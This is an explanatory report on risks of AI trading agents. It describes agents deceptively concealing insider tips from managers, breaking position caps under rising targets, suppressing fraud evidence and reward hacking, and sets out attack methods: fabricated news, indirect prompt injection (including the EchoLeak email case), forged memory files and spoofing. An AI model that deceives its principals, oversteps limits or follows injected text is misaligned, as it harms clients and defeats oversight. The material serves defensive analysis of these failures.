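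In the Wang and Saxena experiment, the effect of adding more agents depended on how they were arranged. When agents debated as equals, attacks still succeeded 74% of the time. When a central agent combined the others' reports, the rate fell to 9%. The false story still appeared in an intermediate agent's report, but the final decision usually didn't follow it. A deployer could reasonably add a central agent, but at a 9% success rate, an attacker who can keep posting for free will eventually succeed.

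### Injected instructions

An ordinary trading program treats a news item as data, however the item is worded. A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the news as text, and may follow an instruction that someone has hidden in the news. This attack is called *prompt injection*, or *indirect prompt injection* when the text reaches the model through a source such as a web page or an email. An agent that follows the hidden instruction becomes a confused deputy, using its own authority for the attacker's purpose.

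*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case outside finance. EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, could expose sensitive data after the assistant processed a specially written email, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched it.

The trading experiments disagree on how well injection works. Injected instructions succeeded only 14% of the time against the agent that Wang and Saxena also attacked with fabricated news. They suggest that a model with a clear trading goal will not abandon it just because a message tells it to. *Fake News, Real Crashes* therefore ranks false information as a much greater danger than injection.

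*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) reports a different order for a system of several agents that used GPT-4.1. With 10% of the input poisoned, the attacks had these pooled success rates:

| Attack | Aimed at a purchase | Aimed at a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| Indirect injection | 24.0% | 29.8% |
| Persuasive adversary | 53.3% | 41.7% |

In this study, injected instructions worked slightly better than poisoned data. The two studies used different models and systems, and this one tested attacks aimed at a particular direction of trade while the other counted any change, so neither ranking is likely to hold for every agent. Results also varied widely by asset. Injection aimed at a sale succeeded 75% of the time for Tesla but only 7% for Nvidia, partly because some assets could be attacked on only a few days. In another test, a 100% success rate for Microsoft was based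 on only three days.

Telling a model to distrust suspicious text is a weak defence. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, no attack succeeded against one model when the text was explicitly labelled as adversarial, but 46% succeeded when the same content appeared unlabelled among real news. A real attacker would not add the label. Wang and Saxena also cite an earlier attack that cut a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points using lookalike characters and hidden text in headlines. A firm can remove much of that risk by converting headlines to plain, standard characters before the model receives them, but this does not stop false stories written in normal English.

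### Corrupted memory

Many trading agents store notes and trading records between sessions. An attacker who changes these records can influence the agent long after losing access to it. *TradeTrap* (2025) describes an experiment in which the attack added fictitious trades to the agents' position files after each genuine session. The agents then used the false records in later decisions.

The researchers measured the damage by trading performance, so their experiment has no success rate to compare with those for injection. Performance fell substantially, and the agents' exposure drifted from what it should have been. The agents did not take on extreme debt or trade erratically, either of which would have made the attack easier to notice. The attacker needs write access to the agent's files, which is much more access than posting a false story requires.

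To see how such a drift can build up, suppose an agent should hold 100,000 shares and does. A forged purchase of 20,000 raises the recorded holding to 120,000, so the agent sells 20,000. Its record now shows 100,000 again, but it actually holds 80,000. If the attacker repeats this after each session, the agent will have sold everything after five sessions, in modest orders of 20,000 shares that the account owned.

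Checking the broker's record before each decision would reveal the first forged purchase. The agent should read its positions from that record and use its own memory only for notes. Some notes, such as a lesson the agent drew from an earlier trade, have no outside record to check against. Storing the source and date of each note at least lets staff delete every note from a source they no longer trust.

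### Keeping keys and limits outside the model

Since a model may follow false or hostile text, a firm should assume that it will sometimes request the wrong trade. The firm can restrict what such a request achieves by handling it in four steps:

1. The model names the asset, side, quantity and limit price.
2. A separate gateway checks the request against limits that the model cannot change.
3. If the request passes, the gateway adds the trading key and sends the order.
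4. The gateway returns the result to the model without the key.

A hostile message cannot make the model reveal the key, because the model never had it. The limits also need to be outside the model's control. A hostile message can cause the model to ignore limits that appear only in its instructions, and the model might change limits stored in a file that its tools can edit. Qi and colleagues likewise recommend giving each tool only the permissions it needs, restricting its credentials and running it in a sandbox.

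In the seven code releases that Wang and Saxena audited, no code outside the language model enforced a position limit or an automatic sale after losses. This is less alarming because none of the releases could send an order to a market, but anyone who connects one to a broker will also have to build these limits.

A gateway can limit the loss from a bad trade, but it doesn't improve the model's decisions. In the experiment with fabricated news, the agent committed $16,000, or 80% of its buying power, to a trade. If a gateway had allowed only $2,000 of new positions a day, a 10% loss on that trade would have been $200 instead of $1,600. The limit would have restricted the agent's good trades just as much.

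### Attacks made of normal orders

Changed parameters, forged positions and false news can produce orders that pass every pre-trade check. *Spoofing*, in which a trader tries to mislead others about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel, can do the same. Many trading programs use the list of waiting orders to predict price movements, so a spoofer can influence them without access to their systems.

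In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, a futures trader who had used a program to mislead other traders in 2011. The program placed a small order that he wanted to fill, then large orders on the opposite side of the market. Other traders adjusted their prices in response to the large orders, and the small order filled at a better price. The program then cancelled the large orders and repeated the process in the other direction. The program's developer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months and received a three-year prison sentence.

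The pattern of his orders was clearer evidence of fraud than any one of these orders, whose size and price did not establish that it was fraudulent. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. A high cancellation rate alone would prove little, because honest firms that continuously offer to buy and sell also cancel most of their orders as prices change.

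A trading program can partly protect itself by giving little weight to very recent orders, or by relying more on completed trades. Coscia's large orders lasted a fraction of a second, so a program that ignored orders for their first second would have been hard to fool this way. It would also react more slowly to genuine demand, which a high-frequency firm may not accept.

A firm must also make sure that its own programs and clients don't manipulate the market. The European Commission requires the firm to monitor all its orders and transactions automatically and to be able to replay them afterwards. Staff must report suspicious activity to the compliance department, which may have to report it to the regulator. The monitoring system can produce its alerts as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if the process is partly manual. It can therefore catch someone who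 spoofs every day, but it may not stop the first day's trades.

An insider who leaks a program's orders is harder still to detect, because the orders themselves are exactly what the firm intended. Suppose a program buys $10 million of shares a day, and an accomplice who buys just ahead of it raises its cost by 0.05%, or $5,000 a day. If the program's trading cost normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1%, the uncertainty in its average cost after *n* days is

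0.1% ÷ √n

The extra 0.05% takes 16 trading days to reach twice that uncertainty, a common threshold for suspicion. By then the leak has cost the firm $80,000.

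## Systems that learn and trading agents built on language models

A program can make harmful trades within its limits, even if nobody attacks it, when the principal gives it a goal and leaves it to find the means. When the pension fund's program sells 1,282 shares every five minutes, a person has chosen the method and others can object to it beforehand. If a program is told instead to earn as much as possible, the principal may learn its method only from the trades.

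### Rules, rewards and goals in words

A person writes a fixed rule line by line. A trained *policy*, which is a procedure for choosing an action in each situation, usually comes from *reinforcement learning*. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts itself to earn more. As Qi and colleagues explain, training tries to maximise the expected value of

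r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second and so on, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In trading, the reward is usually profit. A language-model agent receives its goal in ordinary words, and most of its behaviour comes from a model that another company trained for general use.

| System | What people can review beforehand | What can change in use | What a passed test suggests |
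|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Every line of the rule | Its inputs | The same inputs will give the same orders |
| Trained policy | The reward, the training data and simulated trades | The policy, if training continues | Similar behaviour in similar markets |
| Language-model agent | Instructions, tools and limits | Its notes, the text it reads, the supplier's model and sometimes its own code | Similar behaviour with the same goal and wording |

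Engineers call it *reward hacking* when training exploits an error in the reward. Suppose a firm subtracts $100,000 from the reward whenever its simulator detects a broken rule, but the simulator detects only one breach in ten. The average penalty per breach is then $10,000, and training will favour any breach that earns more. To enforce the rule, the firm needs an order check outside the policy.

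A policy can also learn from recorded trades, which avoids experiments with real money. But Qi and colleagues warn that such a policy may behave unpredictably if the live market differs even slightly from the records.

### An algorithm that learned to manipulate a benchmark

A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an average of recent trading prices, that other contracts use to set payments. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a market in which one trader had a reason to move the benchmark, because the value of its holding outside the market depended on it. This trader used simple strategies in some cases and strategies produced by reinforcement learning in others. The many other traders had no stake in the benchmark and followed simple strategies that did not learn.

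The manipulator earned less from its trades but gained significantly more from the benchmark. Suppose a contract pays its owner $1 million for each dollar the benchmark rises. If the owner's program overpays for shares by $200,000 in total and this raises the benchmark by 50 cents, its reward is

−$200,000 + (0.50 × $1,000,000) = $300,000

Training will reinforce those purchases, even though nobody mentioned manipulation. The counterparty to the contract loses $500,000. In the simulation, the traders as a group also made a net profit when the benchmark gains were included, and outsiders with the opposite position probably bore the loss.

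Megan Shearer did this work in the research group of Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Risks to the Financial Sector* reports that Wellman told a Senate committee it was unclear how laws that depend on intent would apply to an algorithm that learns to manipulate markets on its own. The experiment shows that such learning is possible, but not how often it happens in real markets, because the simulated trader had a strong incentive to manipulate and the market was simple.

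Wellman recommends using simulations to understand an algorithm before its release. A firm could run its policy three times, once with a contract that gains when the benchmark rises, once with a contract that gains when it falls, and once with no contract. If the policy buys in the first run, sells in the second and does neither in the third, it is probably trading to move the benchmark. The order check would probably not reveal this.

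### The parts of a trading agent

Xia and colleagues divide a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Suppose an agent manages an account of $1 million and may hold at most 20% of it in one company. Its data tools fetch prices, news and the account's holdings. Its memory includes the text of the current task, a searchable store of earlier notes and structured records. The language model uses this information to write a plan, for example to raise one holding from $150,000 to $250,000. An order tool turns the plan into an order for $100,000 of shares, and the agent saves the result in memory.

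Qi and colleagues place a control at each stage. Software can check the data when it arrives, compare the plan with the limits, restrict what the order tool may do, look for unusual results afterwards, and record everything in a tamper-evident log. In this example, the software could reject the plan because 25% is too much and let the agent try again. But the agent might still send an order that differs from its plan, so a gateway between the order tool and the broker should enforce the binding limit by refusing any purchase above $50,000.

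An agent also needs time to reason, and Xia and colleagues warn that the market may have moved before it acts. The agent may combine a current price with an old news item. If it takes 30 seconds to produce an order, the gateway should check that order against the latest price instead of the one in the agent's plan.

Published designs seldom describe safety controls in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Wang and Saxena's audit of seven code releases, described earlier, found no position limit enforced outside the language model. Xia and colleagues count how many of 80 trading systems document each of four research practices. For instance, 48 document how assets were chosen without leaving out failed companies, and 47 document how orders are filled. Neither practice concerns limits or emergency stops. One system's official code repository contained only pseudocode, an outline that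 a computer cannot run. Without working code, a reader may be unable to tell whether "risk control" means a program that can block an order or a sentence in the agent's instructions.

### The insider-trading experiment of 2023

In November 2023, Fortune (2023) reported on a demonstration by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In the demonstration, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the role of an investment manager in a simulated company. The model was under pressure to perform and received a tip about an unannounced merger. It traded on the tip, then left the tip out of its report to its manager, although the prompt contained no instruction to lie.

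In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that the experiment does not establish where the deception came from. The researchers supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity, and how often the model traded on the tip varied greatly with how strongly the prompt discouraged it. The model's wording was also partly random. Shkolnikov compares this with a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. Such a system will trade and deny it a quarter of the time without aiming to mislead anyone.

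The cause of a false report matters for choosing a remedy, even though the principal receives the same report whatever the cause. Shkolnikov recreated the situation with two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured how strongly each favoured concealment before it selected an answer. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when the manager did. Random word choice cannot explain that difference. But the size of the difference depended heavily on the wording of the question. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positively framed questions and 8 with negatively framed ones.

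Giving the models an explicit concealment strategy, rather than only a motive, raised the preference by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. A firm should therefore avoid instructions that encourage selective reporting. It should also compile its trading reports from the broker's records and a log of what the agent read, so it doesn't need to rely on the agent's account.

### What newer models do under pressure

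Results from tests for covert deception have become more encouraging. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports less deception from GPT-5 than from OpenAI's earlier o3, although GPT-5 still falsified measurements for auditors in some tests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 had low rates of covert deception, similar to its two predecessors. The 2023 scenario is now a weak test because descriptions of it have been public for years and may be in newer models' training data.

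Agents also break rules without hiding it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents that handled purchasing for a company openly justified their violations. An auditor who reads the log could catch these violations, but the purchase will already have gone through unless something blocked it first.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight language models on 828 cases in simulated economic jobs, including portfolio management with a cap on risky positions. When a user explicitly asked for a trade above the cap, none of the models made it. When the models were given only a return target, two broke the cap in 92% and 94% of their actions, and two others did so in more than 30%.

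In a longer test, the agents traded for 30 periods, and the researchers raised the target after every ten. After the first increase, the agents could not reach the target with permitted trades. The table gives the percentage of actions that broke the position cap.

| Model | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
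| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| Average of all eight | 0% | 87.5% | 84% |

In a matched test where the target stayed the same, no model broke the cap in any period. The same models took both tests, so the higher target explains the breaches. GPT-5.4 broke a rule in only 0.3% of its actions in the separate portfolio cases. In a similar hiring test, it never paid less than the legal minimum wage, even when it could not meet its cost target otherwise. A model's compliance with one rule under one target is therefore poor evidence that it will comply when the rule or target is different.

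The test was harsh because the agents could not meet the target without breaking the cap. But a person in that position would be expected to miss the target and explain why. The percentages leave out cases in which an agent took no action. The eight models did not include the strongest ones available by late 2026.

These breaches would have been easy to stop. Ling and colleagues detected them by comparing the numbers in each order with the cap, and a gateway can make the same comparison before the order leaves. A principal can also check that a target is achievable. If an agent may put 20% of a portfolio in shares with an expected return of 10%, and the rest in bonds that return 2%, the highest return it can expect is

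(20% × 10%) + (80% × 2%) = 3.6%

A target of 5% would give it a reason to break the limit.

Other tests also suggest that pressure affects whether agents follow rules. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents running simulated coffee businesses committed no misconduct when simply told to maximise income. Under combined pressures in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), GPT-5 completed 98.2% of its tasks but followed the rules in only 35.2%. A firm that measured only task completion would have missed the rule-breaking.

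In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), models frequently judged their own actions unethical when asked afterwards, which suggests that they can often recognise when they are breaking a rule. A separate review before each action might therefore prevent some violations, though it would be less dependable than a fixed limit. The choice of model matters too. Rivasseau and Fung (2026) found in *I must delete the evidence* that most of 16 recent models suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profit, while some strongly resisted.

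### Whether agents earn money

A rising market can make an agent look skilful. Investors separate an agent's return into two parts:

return = alpha + beta × market return

*Beta* measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and *alpha* is the part of the return that beta does not explain. If the market rises by 20%, an agent with a beta of 1.2 and no alpha earns 24%. It has beaten the market without choosing better shares, and it would lose 24% if the market fell by 20%.

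Some of the agents in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but their trades did no better than random choices of stocks from the same sectors. They also earned as much without news headlines as with them, although that comparison was small and covered only the crash of 2020. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) likewise attributes most of its agents' returns to general exposure to the market and to common types of shares. One model's stock selection had an alpha near zero, and the others' alphas were negative.

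A language model can also do well in a backtest by remembering what happened. If its training data includes articles about a company's success in 2023, it can choose to buy the shares in a simulation of 2022 without any forecasting skill. To guard against this, researchers can hide the names and dates, or test only on events after the model's training ended. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) used both methods and concluded that the models' only advantage came from memorized data. Even when the agents could see company names, the study could not reliably distinguish the results of three models from those of a rule that always bought.

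Short records are weak evidence for good agents as well as bad ones. If an agent's yearly alpha averages *a* and varies with a standard deviation of *s*, the number of years needed for the average to reach twice its own uncertainty is

(2s ÷ a)²

With an alpha of 2% and a standard deviation of 10%, this takes 100 years. An exceptional alpha of 10% would still take four.

Zhu and Cai found few audited records of AI trading with real money. They also cite evidence that hedge funds marketed as using AI lost their early advantage as the technology spread. The same could happen to a successful agent. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, cautions that test results with similar labels can rest on evidence of very different strength. An impressive backtest is therefore not a good enough reason for a customer to grant an agent authority.

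### What agents can do well

An agent can be useful without beating the market. A person who checks 200 holdings every morning may hurry through the last fifty, while an agent can run the same checks on each one. A conventional program can compare a holding with its cap, but an agent can also read a company's new filing and report that its debts fall due earlier than expected. Zhu and Cai say the benefits of AI include detecting operational problems and analyzing possible scenarios better.

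Such help could matter most to people who can't afford a risk manager. Suppose a customer has $6,000 of her $10,000 savings in her employer's shares. If the shares fall by 30%, she loses $1,800, perhaps just as her job is at risk. An agent could point this out and explain what selling some shares would involve. To do this, it would need access to her account data but no authority to trade.

If she does want to delegate trading, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* recommends that the owner supply the strategy and let the agent carry it out. She might decide to reduce the holding to 20% over six months and have the agent make the sales. The refusals in Ling and colleagues' experiment suggest that an agent could refuse a customer's impulsive request to exceed her own limit, though a gateway would enforce the limit more reliably.

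### Approving a strategy that rewrites itself

In November 2026, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) asked how to approve a strategy that rewrites itself. An approval normally applies to a particular version, which a trading agent may have replaced by the next day.

A strategy can change even if its code does not. Xia and colleagues define *self-evolution* as updates that the agent manages and keeps for later decisions, including lessons stored in memory and changes to its code. An agent that records "large positions recover quickly" after a lucky trade may take larger positions from then on.

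**Freezing versions** keeps the trading system the same as the one people tested. The firm has to freeze the model, instructions, tools and memory as well as the code. It must also freeze the target, since raising it was enough to make unchanged models break the position cap. A frozen agent is easier to investigate after an accident, but it can't learn from a changing market. If the supplier withdraws the model, the firm needs a new approval.

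Approving the limits instead of the strategy lets the agent change any number of times, because a limit such as a $50 million exposure cap applies to every version. Such limits are the best protection against a sudden large loss, but they don't establish that the trades are lawful or sensible. The program that manipulated a benchmark could have done so without exceeding a generous cap.

**Testing again after each change** can catch problems that limits miss. Suppose an agent rewrites itself on each of 250 trading days a year, 1% of the new versions are dangerous, and the test misses 10% of those. The expected number of dangerous versions released is

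250 × 1% × 10% = 0.25 a year

or one every four years. The risk is greater if the agent can keep revising a rejected version. With ten independent attempts, a dangerous idea has a 65% chance of passing at least once. The firm should therefore hide the test cases from the agent and limit the number of attempts. Testing also takes time. If a test consists of 299 runs of two minutes each, one after another, it takes about ten hours, which rules out hourly changes.

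**Requiring human approval above a threshold** reserves people's attention for large decisions, but small ones can add up. *EAIR* (2026) tested this in a simulated customer service department. Each agent could approve payments of up to $20 on its own, and the agents shared a spending cap of $40 a quarter. They exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, in 47 of those through individually permitted payments. The agents had access to the cap but did not reliably apply it to the next payment. A threshold for each action therefore also needs an enforced limit on the total. The same applies to changes in a strategy, because an agent could make a large change in many small steps.

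A regulator could combine the four. The agent would write new versions in an isolated copy with no access to the market, while a frozen version traded under fixed limits. Once a week, the firm would test one candidate on hidden cases, and it would keep the old version in case it needed to roll back. A person would have to approve any change to the goal, the permitted assets or the limits, however small. With 52 releases a year and the same error rates, a dangerous version would get through about once every 19 years instead of every four. The live strategy could be up to a week out of date, which a pension fund could probably accept but a high-frequency firm might not.

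## Supervision by people and responsibility for the outcome

"Human oversight" can mean approving each new version of a trading strategy or approving every order the strategy sends. A person has time to read one new version a week, but for many programs nobody could approve every order. A firm therefore has to specify what its supervisor will do.

### Approving, watching and setting the mandate

A person can approve each order before the program sends it, an arrangement usually called a *human in the loop*. She can instead watch the program trade and intervene when something looks wrong. Or she can set the mandate, let the program trade within it and review the results afterwards.

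Suppose a program produces 20 orders a second and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each. While she reads the first order, the program produces 200, so she finishes it with 199 still waiting. In a trading day of six and a half hours she can review 2,340 orders out of 468,000. The firm would need 200 reviewers who never took a break, and every order would go out at least ten seconds after the program chose its price. One reviewer can keep up only if

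orders per second × seconds per review ≤ 1

The pension fund's program sends 78 orders a day, and approving them all would take a supervisor 13 minutes. A customer whose agent trades twice a week can easily approve every trade.

Someone who watches the program doesn't have to read every order, but she may find a fault late. If the same reviewer checks a random order every ten seconds after it has gone out, she will find a fault that affects every order on her first check. A fault that affects one order in 1,000 will take her 1,000 checks on average, or nearly three hours. By then the program will have sent about 200,000 orders, 200 of them faulty. She can find faults sooner by monitoring totals, such as positions and losses, but the program keeps trading while she reacts.

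Supervising a program by setting its mandate works at any trading speed, because the person acts only before and after trading. During trading, only the limits protect the principal. With a loss limit of $1 million a day and a review every Friday, a program can lose $5 million before anyone considers whether to keep running it.

| The person's role | What restricts it | What she can still prevent |
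|---|---|---|
| Approves each order | Number of orders | Any bad order she recognises |
| Watches and intervenes | Her reaction time | Whatever the program has not yet done |
| Sets the mandate and reviews results | Quality of the limits | A repeat of the same loss |

Companies that offer trading agents to individuals give their customers different roles, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade and lets her disconnect the agent at any time, so she can monitor it when she is available. Public, another brokerage, has the customer approve an agent before it starts. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, built its agent tool around the customer's limits on trade size and spending. Its competitor Kraken says it is keeping a human in the loop.

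### Supervising a system that rarely fails

Pilots have supervised automatic systems for decades, and Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, ask what high-frequency traders could learn from them. They begin with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which suggests that the more advanced a control system becomes, the more important its human operator's contribution is. A firm automates a task because it believes the machine will do it better, then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it correctly.

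One problem is loss of skill. Pilots who rely on automation get less practice at recovering from a stall, or at abandoning a landing approach and climbing away to try again. A trader who used to sell large blocks of shares by hand would have had a fair idea of how many the market could absorb in an hour, but she may lose that sense after five years of watching a program do it. She will need the skill most when the program has failed in an unexpected way, quite possibly in market conditions she has never traded in herself.

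A person supervising a trading program may also not know what it is doing. Pilots who lose track of their automation ask questions such as "Why did it do that?" A person needs a mental model of a system to intervene sensibly, and Baxter and Cartlidge argue that traders find this model harder to maintain once they no longer control the trades. Their first intervention may therefore be based on very little information. It is also late, because 15,000 to 20,000 of the fastest trades in 2013 could fit into the time a person needs to respond to a light or a sound.

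People can miss a fault even in a simple market. In a laboratory experiment that Cartlidge ran with Dave Cliff, human volunteers traded alongside robots, and a programming error made the robots trade at prices far from the market's natural level. Nobody noticed the error until the researchers analysed the data after trading had ended.

People find it hard to watch a nearly unchanging screen for more than about 30 minutes. Air traffic control limits how long controllers spend at their displays, and a trading firm could do the same. Shorter shifts would help supervisors stay attentive, but no one, however alert, can follow individual trades at the speed of automated systems.

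Baxter and Cartlidge also point out that people get practice from a system that often raises alarms, so a system that seldom needs help requires the most training. If a program has one real emergency every two years and eight people take turns watching it, each of them will face an emergency about once in 16 years. A checklist can help someone with so little experience, but Baxter and Cartlidge cite the crash of Swissair Flight 111 as a case where following checklists made a bad situation worse.

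Aviation is better than financial trading at learning from its accidents. In Britain, a body independent of the aviation regulator investigates air accidents. After American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about 20 minutes in May 2010, the market regulators investigated the event themselves. They took almost five months, and many people rejected their explanation.

Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that caused no accident. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American aviation since 1976, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it promptly. A trading firm could likewise waive penalties for staff who promptly report inadvertent mistakes. A trader who types an extra zero and catches it in time has found a weakness in the order screen, but she will probably not report it if doing so could cost her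 a bonus.

Baxter and Cartlidge argue by analogy with aviation and did not test their lessons at trading firms. They also note that technology changes much faster in trading than in aviation. Engineers conceived one aircraft data link in 1975, but it became mandatory for aircraft flying under visual rules in Europe only in 2005. Traders typically introduce new algorithms every few weeks, so a supervisor's training can go out of date much faster than a pilot's.

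### Measuring over-reliance

Psychologists have measured how much people relax when a machine seems dependable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, but 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers did much better when watching the gauges was their only task.

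This is a reason for a trading firm not to give the person who watches a program a second job. It also suggests that she is less likely to notice a failure after the program has run well for a long time. To keep her alert without making the program less reliable, the firm can add simulated faults to her display and count how many she catches.

People may also follow a machine's bad advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid did not report an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

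If these rates applied to people who approve trades, a reviewer who was shown 10 bad proposals among 1,000 would miss 0.3 of them on average if she worked unaided, and about four if she relied on the program's own warnings. The figures for traders could be quite different, because the students had little experience and no money at stake. But the direction of the effect is a good reason not to count a person's approval as an independent check when all her information comes from the program she is checking.

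### What a supervisor needs

She needs alerts that are usually worth reading. Suppose a monitor examines a program every minute, catches 99% of real faults and wrongly flags only 1% of normal minutes. If the program has one faulty minute every 50 trading days, the monitor will produce

50 days × 390 minutes × 1% = 195

false alarms for each fault. A supervisor who has found nothing wrong 195 times will probably not rush to look at the next alert. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% leaves about two false alarms for each real one, though the firm may then have to accept that the monitor misses more faults. The alert should also contain what she needs to act, such as "Program 7 holds $62 million against a limit of $50 million", and tell her how to stop it.

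The person supervising a trading program needs the authority to stop it without asking the people who profit from it. The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading requires real-time monitoring both by the trader in charge and by a risk function independent of that trader. Independence matters because stopping a program for a false alarm reduces the trader's bonus. If a program earns $2,000 a minute and the trader's bonus is 10% of the profit, a ten-minute stop costs the trader $2,000. A risk manager on a fixed salary loses nothing, so she may stop programs too readily. The firm should therefore review her unnecessary stops but not punish those that were reasonable, or she will soon hesitate as much as the trader.

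Finally, she needs to practice. If each of the eight people who share the watch has one unannounced drill every three months, the group will go through 64 drills for every real emergency. As well as testing the kill switch, a useful drill can begin with a small, ambiguous sign of trouble, such as a position slightly too large, because a person told at the start that the program has failed gets no practice in noticing it. The drill should also include selling a leftover position by hand, so that people keep the skill.

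A firm that cannot give a supervisor these things should not count her as a safeguard. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system she had little power to control. A supervisor who has five seconds to approve each order is in that position.

### Who answers for a bad trade

Take the program that sold all 100,000 of the pension fund's shares instead of 10,000. If the fund buys back the extra 90,000 at a price 1% higher, it loses $45,000. The trades bind the fund, which is the *client*, even though nobody there wanted them. The fund can claim the $45,000 from the asset management *firm* if the firm broke their contract.

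The firm might in turn have a claim against the developer that supplied the program. If their contract caps the developer's liability at $20,000, the firm still bears $25,000. A contract can divide the cost of a mistake in almost any way, but it can't transfer the firm's duties to its regulator. The firm accepted those duties when it became a regulated business, and using a program only changes how it carries them out. If delegation removed them, every firm could escape its duties by automating them. The program can't take over these duties either, because it is not a legal person and has no money to pay a fine.

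The *broker* has duties of its own under the Market Access Rule, which apply whoever or whatever chose the order.

Within the firm, a named senior manager may be personally responsible for a trading program. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires financial firms to record which senior manager is responsible for which activities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her only if it shows that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. She has to be able to explain who approved the program, which limits applied and what staff did about earlier warnings. Under the same regime, the firm must certify at least once a year that less senior people who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

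These arrangements work reasonably well when one regulated firm chooses and runs the program. In a retail account, however, the customer chooses an agent, an AI company runs the model, and the broker supplies the connection. Finder reports that Robinhood's disclosures describe connected agents as third-party tools that the broker does not control, supervise or audit, and state that the customer assumes all the risk of their trades.

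Such a disclaimer may settle who bears an ordinary loss, but American securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with its rules. A broker that fails to check an order's size therefore can't rely on the customer's signature. It is much less clear which other duties the broker has. Regulation Best Interest, for example, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. If the customer's own agent picked the trade, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation.

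### Offences that require intent

Responsibility for a loss is easier to assign than criminal guilt, which can depend on intent. Spoofing, for example, requires placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Prosecutors were able to prove that intent against Michael Coscia partly because his programmer testified.

Suppose a firm instead trains a policy to maximise profit, and the policy learns to place large orders, wait for others to react, and then cancel them. The harm to other traders is the same as in Coscia's case, but no one asked for the tactic and perhaps no one at the firm knows about it. The policy has a reward to maximise, but that is not the state of mind the law requires of a person. Michael Wellman raised this difficulty with the Senate committee.

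The firm may not remain innocent for long. If its compliance staff see on Monday that a third of the policy's small orders fill and almost none of its large ones do, whoever lets it trade again on Tuesday knows about the pattern. That knowledge does not always prove intent, but it makes an innocent explanation harder to believe, and some offences require only recklessness. A principal who tells an agent to earn 5% a month and never to explain how may be trying to avoid such knowledge. If the law protected her, principals could easily escape liability by delegating to an agent and choosing not to learn what it does.

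Regulators can also proceed without proving that anyone intended to deceive. The SEC can penalise a broker for failing to reasonably supervise its staff. Market abuse rules in the European Union and Britain go further in civil cases by prohibiting orders likely to give false or misleading signals, whatever the trader intended. But because honest firms can also cancel most of their orders, a rule based only on effects needs a good test of what counts as misleading. For trading programs that learn, a duty to test for manipulation and monitor the results is probably the better remedy, because people at the firm can control how they test and monitor.

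### The dispute in 2026

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on 30 June (*Agents of change*, 2026) that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed. For payments, she listed open questions about how users authorise an agent to make many transactions and who is liable for a mistaken or fraudulent one.

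The rate of 20 orders a second supports Breeden's view of fast trading, but it doesn't show that approval is obsolete in general, since approval remains practical for a customer whose agent trades twice a week. Breeden also said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, so her speech was more a warning about what might happen than a report of a failure.

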